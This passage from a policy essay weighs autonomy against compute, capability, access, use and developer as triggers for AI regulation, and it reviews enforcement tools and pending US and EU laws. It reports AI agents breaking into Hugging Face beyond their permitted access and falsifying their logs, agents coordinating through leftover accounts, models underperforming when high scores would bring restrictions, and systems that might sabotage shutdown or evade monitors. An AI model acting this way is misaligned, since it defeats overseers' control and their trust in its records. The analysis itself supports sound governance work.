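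The service could keep a limit in place, such as a weekly cap on discounts, until someone provides a test of the combination. A small firm could then try out an automation without first paying for an evaluation, and an accidental agent would start with few permissions even if its owner never realized it was an agent. But every service would have to do this separately, and an agent that used ten services could stay within each one's limits while doing a lot of harm in total.

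### Abilities and risks spread across many agents

Even a complete test of one company's system may miss what happens when it interacts with other systems. *Distributional AGI Safety*, a 2025 paper by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes an extreme case. It argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which has general ability alone.

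Their small example is a group of agents producing a financial report. One agent organizes the work, a second finds news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes code to analyze trends. The first agent then combines the results. The group can do a job that none of its members could do alone. A larger network could gain abilities gradually as people add agents, or suddenly when someone introduces better software for dividing up tasks. People might still do small specialized jobs for the network without choosing its objectives.

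This patchwork resembles Drexler's collection of services, but it is particularly hard to test because, unlike a company's product, it has no launch date and no owner. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for networks that routinely solve tasks none of their members can solve alone, and for groups of agents that stay in close and lasting contact. A regulator would have to watch for these signs continuously and would need records from many companies. The researchers also propose keeping markets of agents separate from the open internet and having people check outputs before they affect the real world.

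Agents could also cause harm collectively. Work on multi-agent risk by Hammond and colleagues (2025) covers collusion and failures of coordination. Two theaters' pricing agents might each set sensible prices when tested alone but keep prices high once they can react to each other. Two office assistants might each act as if the other had checked a new account number.

General intelligence spread across a network is still a hypothesis, and Tomašev and colleagues present no experiment that demonstrates it. Unplanned cooperation on a smaller scale has already happened. AISI reports that during the UK tests, one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. Earlier that month, more than a thousand of OpenAI's agents had shared a message board. A test that runs one agent at a time and deletes everything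 each agent leaves behind would miss this behavior.

### Why regulators should still test models

There are far fewer models than systems. In the earlier example, an examiner would test five models instead of 20,480 configurations, and could spend much more time on each. The examiner could also start testing a model before its release, when its developer can still retrain it or decide not to sell it. By the time a customer has assembled a system, the model may already be in use at thousands of other firms.

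All systems built on a model share its faults. If an examiner finds that a model readily treats emails about changed bank details as genuine, its developer can correct this for every customer who uses the hosted version, including customers who don't know they have built an agent. A test of one firm's assistant might reveal the same fault but lead to a fix only in that assistant, such as an added approval step.

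The UK runs support testing models as well as whole systems. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs, and the five remaining models took none in 44 runs. All seven had the same kind of task, open internet access and no filters, so much of the difference probably came from the models.

A model test can miss abilities that appear only when someone later adds better tools. Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", where protective measures begin below the level of ability thought to be dangerous. The size of the buffer is hard to choose. If a regulator had considered 80% on ARC-AGI-3 dangerous and tested Astra only with the standard scaffold, a 20-point buffer would have been enough at maximum reasoning effort. At low effort, the buffer would have had to be more than 60 points, with protective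 measures beginning at a score below 20%.

The examiner can reduce this uncertainty by testing the model in several scaffolds, including the best one available. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends using several scaffolds to judge a model, and testing the deployed combination of model and scaffold to judge a system. In its data, agreement between scaffolds on the ranking of models ranged from 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark to 0.85 on another, where 1 is perfect agreement. A single scaffold may therefore be adequate for some tasks and misleading for others.

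Regulators therefore have good reason to test every leading model for dangerous abilities, and to reserve full system tests for configurations that can do serious harm without a person's approval. The office assistant would need a system test once the manager turned off the clerk's confirmation step, but not while it only drafted replies. The regulator would have to learn of that change some other way, because it could not be detected by testing the model.

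## Is autonomy the right variable for catastrophic risk?

Much of the case for regulating autonomy rests on fears of catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three such outcomes: human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilization, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. Nobody has observed any of them, so the debate over which property of an AI system best predicts them relies on reasoning about causes and on evidence from much smaller harms, such as a small firm's payment to a fraudster.

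### Why losing control takes time

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. To cause this, a system would have to take many actions without anyone correcting it, such as evading monitoring and defeating people's attempts to stop it. A rule that prevented systems from acting for long without correction would therefore prevent this kind of catastrophe, whatever goals the systems had.

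Autonomy matters because researchers can't reliably find out what a model's goals are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three factors that would have to be present for a catastrophe: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives the system the opportunity. People have the most direct control over deployment.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) sets aside capabilities and propensities as too poorly understood and concentrates on a system's deployment context, its affordances (the tools and resources it could use) and its permissions. It argues that harmful malfunctions could occur even if researchers learned to give AI systems the right goals. Limits on permissions would help with such malfunctions too.

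But a catastrophe has many necessary conditions. Electricity is one, and nobody proposes to regulate AI by rationing electricity to office assistants. The argument shows that removing autonomy would prevent a catastrophe, but not that autonomy is the least burdensome condition to remove or the best guide to which systems are dangerous.

The argument also applies to actual autonomy, but a regulator can usually limit only permitted autonomy. The agents that broke into Hugging Face exceeded the autonomy they were permitted. Stix and colleagues warn that a future system could also persuade people to loosen its limits.

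People could lose control while still approving every decision. Suppose a government department accepts every recommendation from an AI system because its staff can no longer judge them. The system has no formal autonomy, and the log records a person's approval for each decision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this passive loss of control and treats it separately. Sienicki and Sienicki count it as a route to permanent disempowerment if people also lose any realistic way to reverse it.

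### Harm from advice

Autonomy is least useful as a warning sign when a person wants to do harm and needs only information. Someone trying to make a biological weapon could ask a chatbot for help and do all the laboratory work themselves. A rule requiring human approval would not stop them, because the attacker would be the one giving approval.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such advice helps. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that resemble the steps for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to the internet and leading language models from mid-2025, with safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet.

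Four people with language models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The models may have helped with some of the work. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, although that difference could be due to chance. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that access to a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. There may therefore have been no benefit at all, and a very large one is unlikely.

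The models often gave participants incorrect genetic sequences and reagents, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. But the participants were novices using models that are now more than a year old. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. This is a company's assessment of its own model rather than a randomized trial, and it concerns more skilled attackers. The two findings are compatible, since an expert team may be able to use advice that a beginner cannot.

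A system can be highly autonomous but almost harmless. Examples include a calculator that runs unsupervised in the background and a small language model that restarts a museum's web server whenever the site crashes.

### Persuasion at machine speed

Mass persuasion falls between these cases. In a 2026 preprint, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and elsewhere compared AI with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after talking to either the AI or a human. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for them.

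In another experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to the AI gave an average of 21.3 pence more than people who had chatted about something unrelated. Professional fundraisers raised donations by 6.6 pence, so the AI was more than three times as effective.

The AI's advantage in changing opinions seems to have come from speed and volume. It wrote about 294 words per reply in under a second, while human debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. A rule requiring a person to read and approve each message would impose a similar delay, so limits on autonomy might reduce the AI's advantage. But the experiment changed speed and length together, so it doesn't show how much a delay alone would reduce it. A campaign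 worker could also copy long AI-written messages into a chat without reading them.

Among participants whom the researchers contacted again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. Hackenburg and colleagues add that the number of people a campaign reaches may matter more than how persuasive each conversation is. An unsupervised system can hold far more conversations than a team of canvassers, so autonomy affects how many people a campaign can reach even where it doesn't change how persuasive the conversations are.

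### The rivals to autonomy

Regulators could use at least five other facts as triggers, and they become known at different times.

| Variable | What it measures | When it is known | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | How far a system acts without a person | Permissions at deployment, behavior only in use | Misses harm that people carry out themselves |
| Training compute | The computation used to make a model | Before training | Misses small specialized models and tools added later |
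| Dangerous-capability threshold | What a model can do in a hazardous field | After someone tests it | Tests can miss an ability or leave out a field |
| Access | The tools and infrastructure a system can reach | When someone connects them | Misses advice, and access that a system gains by itself |
| Use | The task a system performs | At sale if declared, otherwise during use | Malicious users hide their purpose |
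| Developer | A company's size or conduct | Before a model exists | Misses small firms and customers who assemble systems |

**Training compute** has the best timing. A common estimate for a language model is:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Here *N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and *D* is the number of tokens in its training data. Meta trained Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens. Osogami calculates that this took roughly 4 × 10²⁵ operations, about four times the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵. A company knows both *N* and *D* before it starts training. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, providers must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model meets the threshold or they expect it to, which can happen while they are still planning the training.

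Crossing the threshold creates a presumption that the model poses systemic risk. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a provider can contest this by showing that the model's capabilities do not present such a risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Recital 111, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, gives examples of these criteria, including the number of users, the training data, the model's level of autonomy, and the tools it can access. EU law therefore uses compute as a first filter and autonomy as one of several criteria for correcting the result.

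The recital treats compute as an approximation of capability, with a threshold that is expected to change with technology. Training compute does not measure what happens after training. But even Osogami, who would limit autonomous operation instead, concedes that nobody currently has a better way to evaluate existential risks. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, suggest treating compute as a floor. A large training run would be enough to put a model in a stricter tier, but a small one would not prove that it belonged in a looser one.

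Dangerous-capability thresholds are more closely tied to the harm than autonomy is. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework all set levels of ability at which the company must strengthen its security or restrict its product. These thresholds can cover a chatbot that gives dangerous advice as well as an agent that acts on it.

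A threshold works only for dangers the company tracks. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks, and in September Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own. Companies also run most of the tests themselves, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some models score lower when told that high scores would lead to restrictions.

**Access** is often easier to check than ability, because someone has to create an account or connect a tool. Stix and colleagues recommend giving a system only the permissions it needs for its task, a long-established computer security rule called least privilege. Access distinguishes well between the museum's server program and a similar program that controls a dam. Access doesn't help with biological weapons if the attacker already has a laboratory.

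**Use** was the basis of British policy for years. *From Turing to Tomorrow* quotes a 2022 government paper that proposed to "regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself", leaving the work to existing regulators. The argument for this approach is that these regulators know their fields well, and that the same model can be harmless in a school and dangerous in a weapons laboratory. But the launch of ChatGPT later that year strengthened concerns that this was not enough, and *From Turing to Tomorrow* now recommends a regulator for the most advanced AI development as well. Declared uses are also unreliable, because companies cannot list every use of a general system and criminals will hide theirs. Toh and Jain would therefore let a declared purpose raise a system's tier but never lower it.

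Developer-based rules apply to companies rather than models. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for them in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) and suggested that a company's spending on AI research could be a trigger. One advantage is that such rules can cover what a company does with a model it has never sold. California's Senate Bill 53 combines two kinds of trigger, applying its strictest duties to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenues above $500 million.

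A company's conduct can reveal dangers that no test of its model would. One example is how OpenAI's staff handled the early warnings before the Hugging Face incident. But a developer's size is a weak guide to risk once others can modify its model. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a large open model for less than $200 of computation. A rule for wealthy developers would not apply to a small group that did the same.

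### Four cases

The differences are easier to see in cases where a regulator would want to act before harm occurred. The table shows whether each variable would have brought the system under a rule in time.

| Variable | Break-in by unsupervised agents | Advice on a biological weapon | Mass persuasion | Fast trading program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Yes | No | If nobody approves the messages | Yes |
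| Training compute | Yes | If the model is large | If the model is large | No |
| Capability threshold | Yes | Yes | If the list includes persuasion | No |
| Access | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
| Use | Probably not | Only if the user reveals it | If the rule covers campaigning | Yes |
| Developer | Yes | If the developer is large | If the developer is large | No |

A rule based on access would have only partly covered the break-in, because the agents reached systems that OpenAI had not meant them to reach. A rule based on use would probably have missed it, because the agents were being used for internal testing, which such rules often exempt.

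For persuasion, access means accounts on messaging platforms. A platform can limit how many people a new account contacts, but a campaign with thousands of genuine accounts could get around that limit.

The old trading software that caused Knight Capital's losses is the clearest case against relying on measures of advanced AI, because no capability test would have flagged it. A test for autonomy would have, but so would a test for market access, which American regulators chose as the trigger for their rules.

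No row is positive in every column. Autonomy and capability thresholds complement each other well, because a capability threshold covers the weapons advice that autonomy misses, and an autonomy threshold covers the trading program. Access also covers the trading program, so a regulator who already had rules on both capability and access would gain less from adding autonomy. Adding it would help mainly with agents whose access grows after someone has checked it.

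### Would resilience be better?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that the effects of AI depend more on how people adopt it than on what laboratories build. They expect adoption to take decades, particularly where mistakes have serious consequences, because organizations have to change how they work and safety rules already restrict what they may automate. They also distinguish capability from power, because even a very capable model can't control money or machines without access to them.

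Narayanan and Kapoor therefore put most of the defenses outside the model. A model often has no information about whether a persuasive email it writes will be used for marketing or fraud, but an email filter can check the sender and the links. They favor resilience, which means making society better able to withstand and recover from harm, over keeping powerful AI in a few hands. They warn that restricting it to a few companies would create single points of failure.

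This view allows for limits on autonomy in particular places. A power station could require an engineer to approve certain commands, as it would for any unreliable machine. The view gives much less support to a general rule that treats autonomy as dangerous everywhere.

Some of the evidence supports them. In the biology trial, skill at answering questions led to little practical success, partly because laboratory work is hard to learn from text. Most of the effect of AI persuasion disappeared within months. Hugging Face discovered and announced the intrusion before OpenAI had identified its own agents as the cause.

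People who fear loss of control reply that resilience assumes someone will still be able to respond. A bank can refund a stolen payment, and a hospital can restore its files from a backup, but neither method helps if an AI system can keep defeating people's attempts to regain control. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish an extreme disaster from an existential one by whether recovery is possible.

Stix and colleagues also doubt that adoption will be slow. They expect economic and strategic pressure to put advanced AI into critical settings with more tools and fewer restrictions. They predict a "state of vulnerability", in which systems have or could obtain everything they need to cause a loss of control. A malfunction or a conflict of goals could then trigger that loss of control. They present this as a theoretical argument and give no probability.

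A more concrete reply is that the Hugging Face attack came from a company's internal test, so the slow process by which customers learn to trust a product offered no protection. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that ordinary security would have been enough, and that OpenAI had failed to apply it. Both sides can therefore support strict limits on what unsupervised agents can access. They disagree about whether governments should also restrict how capable or autonomous systems become. The answer depends mainly on whether a failure could become irreversible before anyone noticed it.

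### When several variables work together

For loss of control, the three factors in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggest a simple model:

chance of losing control = P(C) × P(H | C) × P(D | C, H)

*C* means that a system is capable enough, *H* that it has a harmful propensity, and *D* that its deployment gives it enough freedom and access. The vertical line means "given that". If the three probabilities are 50%, 20% and 10%, the overall chance is 1%. If strict limits on autonomy and access reduce the last probability from 10% to 1%, the overall chance falls to 0.1%, even if nobody learns anything about the system's goals.

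Multiplication appeals to supporters of autonomy rules because reducing any one factor to zero removes the whole risk. But it works only for a route to harm that requires every factor. Toh and Jain instead assign a system the highest tier indicated by any of their measures. A made-up example, with scores from 0 to 1, shows the problem with each method.

| System | Capability | Autonomy | Access | All three multiplied | Highest score |
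|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert chatbot | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.9 |
| Museum server program | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.9 |
| Expert agent with wide access | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.9 |

Multiplying the scores singles out the agent, but it rates the chatbot as no more dangerous than the museum's program, even though the chatbot might help someone make a weapon. Using the highest score instead catches the chatbot, but it treats the museum's program as strictly as the agent.

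Sienicki and Sienicki avoid a universal formula for this reason. They examine each route to harm separately, because human misuse can be severe with little autonomy, while a failure by an unsupervised system depends on autonomy much more. If there are two independent routes with probabilities *p₁* and *p₂*, then:

chance of at least one catastrophe = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂)

Suppose loss of control and misuse each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, for a total of about 2%. The limits in the earlier example would reduce the risk from loss of control to 0.1%, but the total would fall only to about 1.1%. Further limits on autonomy could not bring it below 1%, so a regulator would do better to focus on reducing misuse.

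These models need numbers that nobody has, and the factors can affect one another. A more capable system may find access on its own, as OpenAI's agents did, and companies are likely to give more freedom to systems that perform well. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe agents by a profile of autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality rather than a single score. A profile is harder to turn into a legal threshold, but a regulator can use different parts of it for different dangers.

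### What would show that autonomy adds information?

Suppose a regulator already knows what a system can do and what it can reach. To find out whether autonomy improves the prediction of harm, researchers could fit this equation to a large set of deployments:

log-odds of harm = a + b × C + c × X + d × A + e × (C × A)

*C* is capability, *X* is access and *A* is autonomy, and the researchers estimate the coefficients from the data. If *d* and *e* are close to zero, autonomy adds little to the prediction. If *e* is large, autonomy matters more in capable systems, which would support a cap on the combination of capability and autonomy. The important test compares how well the equation predicts new incidents with and without autonomy.

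Such data would have to include deployments where nothing went wrong. Finding that most incidents involved autonomous agents is weak evidence that autonomy raises risk if most deployments involve them too. The data would also have to record permitted and actual autonomy separately.

Even complete records could mislead. Companies may give the most freedom to systems with harmless jobs, such as the museum's program, which would make autonomy look safe. Or they may give their strongest models the hardest tasks and the fewest checks, which would make autonomy look more dangerous than it is.

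An experiment could avoid this by changing only one thing at a time. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) is an example, although it tested a different variable. Scaffolds often shorten an agent's long history to fit its model's text limit, and the safety instructions may get lost. The researchers compared agents that had the full history, a shortened one that kept the instructions, and a shortened one that left them out. The rate of loss-of-control behavior was 0% in the first two groups and 87% in the third.

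The researchers ran this comparison in areas where the problem was especially common, so 87% is not a typical rate. But the result shows that agents with similar freedom can behave very differently because of what they remember. Similarly, in the UK AI Security Institute's July runs, one model took most of the unsanctioned actions although all seven had the same freedom, so autonomy can't explain why they behaved differently.

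A similar experiment on autonomy could give a weaker and a stronger model the same tasks, with either narrow or wide access and with or without human approval, making eight groups. Comparing groups that differed only in approval would show how much autonomy mattered at each level of capability and access.

The number of runs needed depends on how rare the harm is. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level:

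runs per group ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

If harm occurs in 1% of runs with approval and 2% of runs without it, detecting the difference takes about 2,300 runs in each group. If the rates are 1 and 2 in 10,000, it takes about 235,000 runs in each group. Researchers could make this comparison in simulations for mistakes such as wrong payments. They can't make it for real catastrophes, so they would have to study smaller incidents, such as attempts to evade monitoring, and assume that these have the same causes as larger ones.

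Limiting autonomy could also be worthwhile even if autonomy doesn't predict which systems are dangerous. If every leading agent ran without human approval, autonomy would not help a regulator identify the dangerous ones, even if requiring approval would have prevented half of the incidents. A regulator needs to know which systems are likely to cause harm when choosing a rule's trigger, and what would prevent that harm when choosing the duties the rule imposes. For some catastrophic risks, the best rule might therefore select systems by capability and limit their autonomy.

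## Who could enforce these rules, and on whom?

To enforce a limit on autonomy, someone has to see how a system is running, and someone has to be able to stop it. These can be different parties. Suppose one company trained the model in the office assistant that paid a fraudster, a second sells access to the model through an API (an interface that lets a customer's software send requests to the model), and a third owns the computers that run the firm's scaffold.

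| Party | What it can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model's behavior in tests, and customers' requests if it hosts the model | New versions, and all access if it hosts the model |
| API provider | The text of each request and the account that sent it | The account, within seconds |
| Cloud operator | Computation, running time and network connections | The computers the scaffold runs on |
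| Business user | The mailbox, the bank connection, the settings and the full log | Any tool or permission, or the whole assistant |
| Outside auditor | Whatever a law or contract opens to inspection | Nothing directly, but it can refuse to certify the system |
| Government | What others report or must hand over | Little directly, but it can order the others to act |

In practice, one company often has several of these roles.

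Suppose a business uses an AI assistant to pay invoices, and a manager removes the step in which a clerk confirms each payment. Only the business can see the whole system, but a regulator can't count on it to report a change its own manager made. The API provider could act fastest, because the assistant stops working without access to the model. But a request to pay an $8,200 invoice looks the same to the provider whether or not a clerk will check the payment. The cloud operator might notice hundreds of machines contacting the same outside server, but it would probably miss a small firm's scaffold, which uses about as much computation as an ordinary website.

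Auditors can't learn much from what developers publish. AI Frontiers' *The Challenges of Governing AI Agents* (2025) describes the AI Agent Index, a database of 67 agents that researchers compiled from public documents and correspondence with developers. As of early 2025, fewer than 20% of the developers had disclosed a formal safety policy, and fewer than 10% had reported outside safety evaluations. Some developers may have run tests without publishing them. An auditor would usually need a legal right to see internal records.

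### Logs, identifiers, reports and shutdown

An activity log is useful as evidence only if nobody can quietly change it. One common method uses a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a piece of text and that changes if anyone alters the text. Each entry's code also depends on the code before it:

code_n = hash(entry_n, code_{n−1})

If the office manager deleted the entry showing that she had switched off the clerk's confirmation, the later codes would no longer match. She could recalculate them all, so someone outside the firm, such as an auditor, should receive the latest code every day.

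This method protects entries after the software writes them, but it doesn't ensure that they're true. Agents in the Hugging Face attack sometimes falsified their records, so the service that carries out an action should keep its own record of it.

An agent identifier would connect each entry to a responsible person or company. The agent would present a signed code with every request, which the bank could use to look up who runs the agent. In IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI*, Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, compares the identifier to a driver's license. But police can see that a car has no license plate, while a bank may not be able to tell an agent without an identifier from the office manager logging in. Identifiers would work best if banks and other services refused automated requests that lacked them.

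Registration has a similar limit. A government can keep a list of large developers and their models, but the theater clerk who connected four services with a scheduler would not register an agent she didn't know she had made.

Incident reports depend on someone noticing the incident. According to ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks*, ten members of Congress noted that OpenAI did not know about its agents' intrusion for a week. If a law then allowed 15 days for a report, as one bill would, the government might not hear about such an intrusion until 22 days after it began.

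Shutdown is simplest when a company hosts the model, since the company can stop answering requests. But shutting down a whole model would also cut off every hospital and power company that relies on it. Suspending one account is less disruptive, but someone has to know which account is responsible.

### Powers that exist in December 2026

The European Union has the strongest of the new powers. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Office can demand documents under Article 91 and, if they are insufficient, evaluate a model under Article 92. It can also fine companies that give incorrect or misleading answers.

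The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 29. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models in use. The other, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data. On October 14, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported checks on OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarizes the report as saying the Office found the companies' voluntary disclosures about the summer's break-ins insufficient. The checks cover the same subjects as the August safety requests, so they may be the same requests rather than new ones. A request is an early step and doesn't mean a company has broken the law.

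The Office oversees models and any systems their developers build on them. National authorities oversee most other systems, so if the office assistant's vendor used another company's model, two authorities would share the case. The Office is also small for its task. It employs about 125 people, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, and its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

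In the United States, binding rules for advanced models come mainly from the states. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as having frontier safety laws. Illinois's law, SB 315, provides for audits. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and registration begins in November 2026 (WXXI News, *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce*, 2026). These laws apply to developers of advanced models, so they would not give an inspector access to a small firm's bank settings.

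Federal oversight is mostly voluntary. President Trump's order of June 2, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (White House), led to a framework that lets developers give the government early access to their models. The order rules out mandatory licensing. In September, advocacy groups complained in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that the framework was not public, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge what the reviews cover.

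The White House accord of September 29 is also voluntary. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed it. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), it focuses largely on measures such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. A company would not break the law by ignoring the accord, although a false public claim about audits might count as a deceptive business practice.

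### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would give the federal government direct shutdown power. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on July 23 (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026).

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would cover systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power. It would apply to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off a user or a suspicious pattern of use, and shut the system down. They would also have to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it.

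The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to act once it determined that an incident had occurred. The company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. Defying an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day. The department would have to check compliance, for example by inspecting the company's premises.

Incidents include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. They also include a system sabotaging its own shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor, or showing "loss of control", which the bill defines as pursuing a goal that the developer or operator did not intend. The department would therefore not always have to wait for harm.

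This last trigger suits accidental agents better than the AI Act's "intended purpose", because a lack of intent brings a system under the rule rather than exempting it. But officials would still have to establish what someone had intended. The theater's scheduler, for instance, pursued exactly the goal its clerk had typed. The triggers for sabotage and concealment depend more on what the system does than on what anyone intended.

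The bill might not have applied to the incident that prompted it. It covers only incidents that happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the Hugging Face attack began in an internal test. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the agents left the test when they escaped. OpenAI could reply that the run was still "other structured testing", a term the bill doesn't define. The revenue requirement might also exclude a model that a company has never sold.

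The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on November 26, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). If it doesn't pass before the new Congress begins on January 3, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Lieu joins the House Democratic leadership that month, which may help him do so. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* reports that Representative Brett Guthrie, a Republican, also supports requiring a kill switch.

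### Other federal proposals

The Stop Rogue AI Act focuses on finding agents. Representative Josh Gottheimer and Representative Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on September 9. *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), the announcement from Gottheimer's office, states that most organizations can't reliably tell how many unauthorized agents are running in their systems, who built them or what they can access. Employees may start such agents, or outside software may contain them.

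The bill would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology a year to write standards for agent inventories, tamper-proof logs and security checks. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* notes that most organizations could ignore the standards, although the bill would push companies bidding for new federal contracts to meet them. An inventory could reveal the theater's scheduler even if no one knew what the clerk intended, but the bill wouldn't require a box office with no federal contracts to make one.

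The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). They would have to publish plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and let independent organizations check their practices. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

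As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would also stop states from adding duties on audits and incident reporting. On November 19, Representative Lori Trahan, one of its two lead sponsors, outlined a new version that would let states keep stricter laws, but she had not released its text by late November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes.

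Gottheimer and Lawler introduced another bill, the American AI Security Act, on November 10. It would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to certain powerful models before release or after substantial changes. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the agency would have 30 days for its review, with a possible 30-day extension. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. This would protect companies from indefinite delays, but the safeguard would depend on the agency having enough staff.

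As of December 4, AP found no clear consensus in Congress on which ideas should become law. Democrats will control both chambers from January and want stronger rules, but President Trump opposes measures that might slow the industry.

### Open-weight models on private hardware

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. No API provider can then read their requests or close their account, and the developer can't switch off the copies. Congressman Ted Lieu acknowledged in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) that his bill, as written, would not affect these models. He called them a difficult problem, because people can change a model however they want once they have it.

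Epoch AI, a research organization, estimated in 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If that is right, the power to shut down hosted models would be the main control on a new ability for only about four months. After that, people could get a similar ability from an open-weight model, which nobody can recall.

Regulators still have some control over the release itself. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic account of the EU rules, explains that an open license doesn't exempt a developer from the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk. The developer must still test the model and reduce its risks. These duties matter most before publication, while the developer can still change or withhold the model.

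Once a system has been published, enforcement depends on what it needs. Large models need many expensive chips, which most people would have to rent, so a government could require cloud operators to identify large customers. The US Commerce Department already tries to control rented computation with a rule, issued on November 16, to stop Chinese developers from using restricted chips through overseas data centers. That rule concerns export controls rather than autonomy, and it wouldn't affect a small model on an office computer, although a bank's spending limit still would.

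### Systems used only inside a laboratory

When an AI system is still inside a laboratory, a regulator knows where the company is, and that one company has the model, the logs and the power to stop a run. But there is often no law that applies before release.

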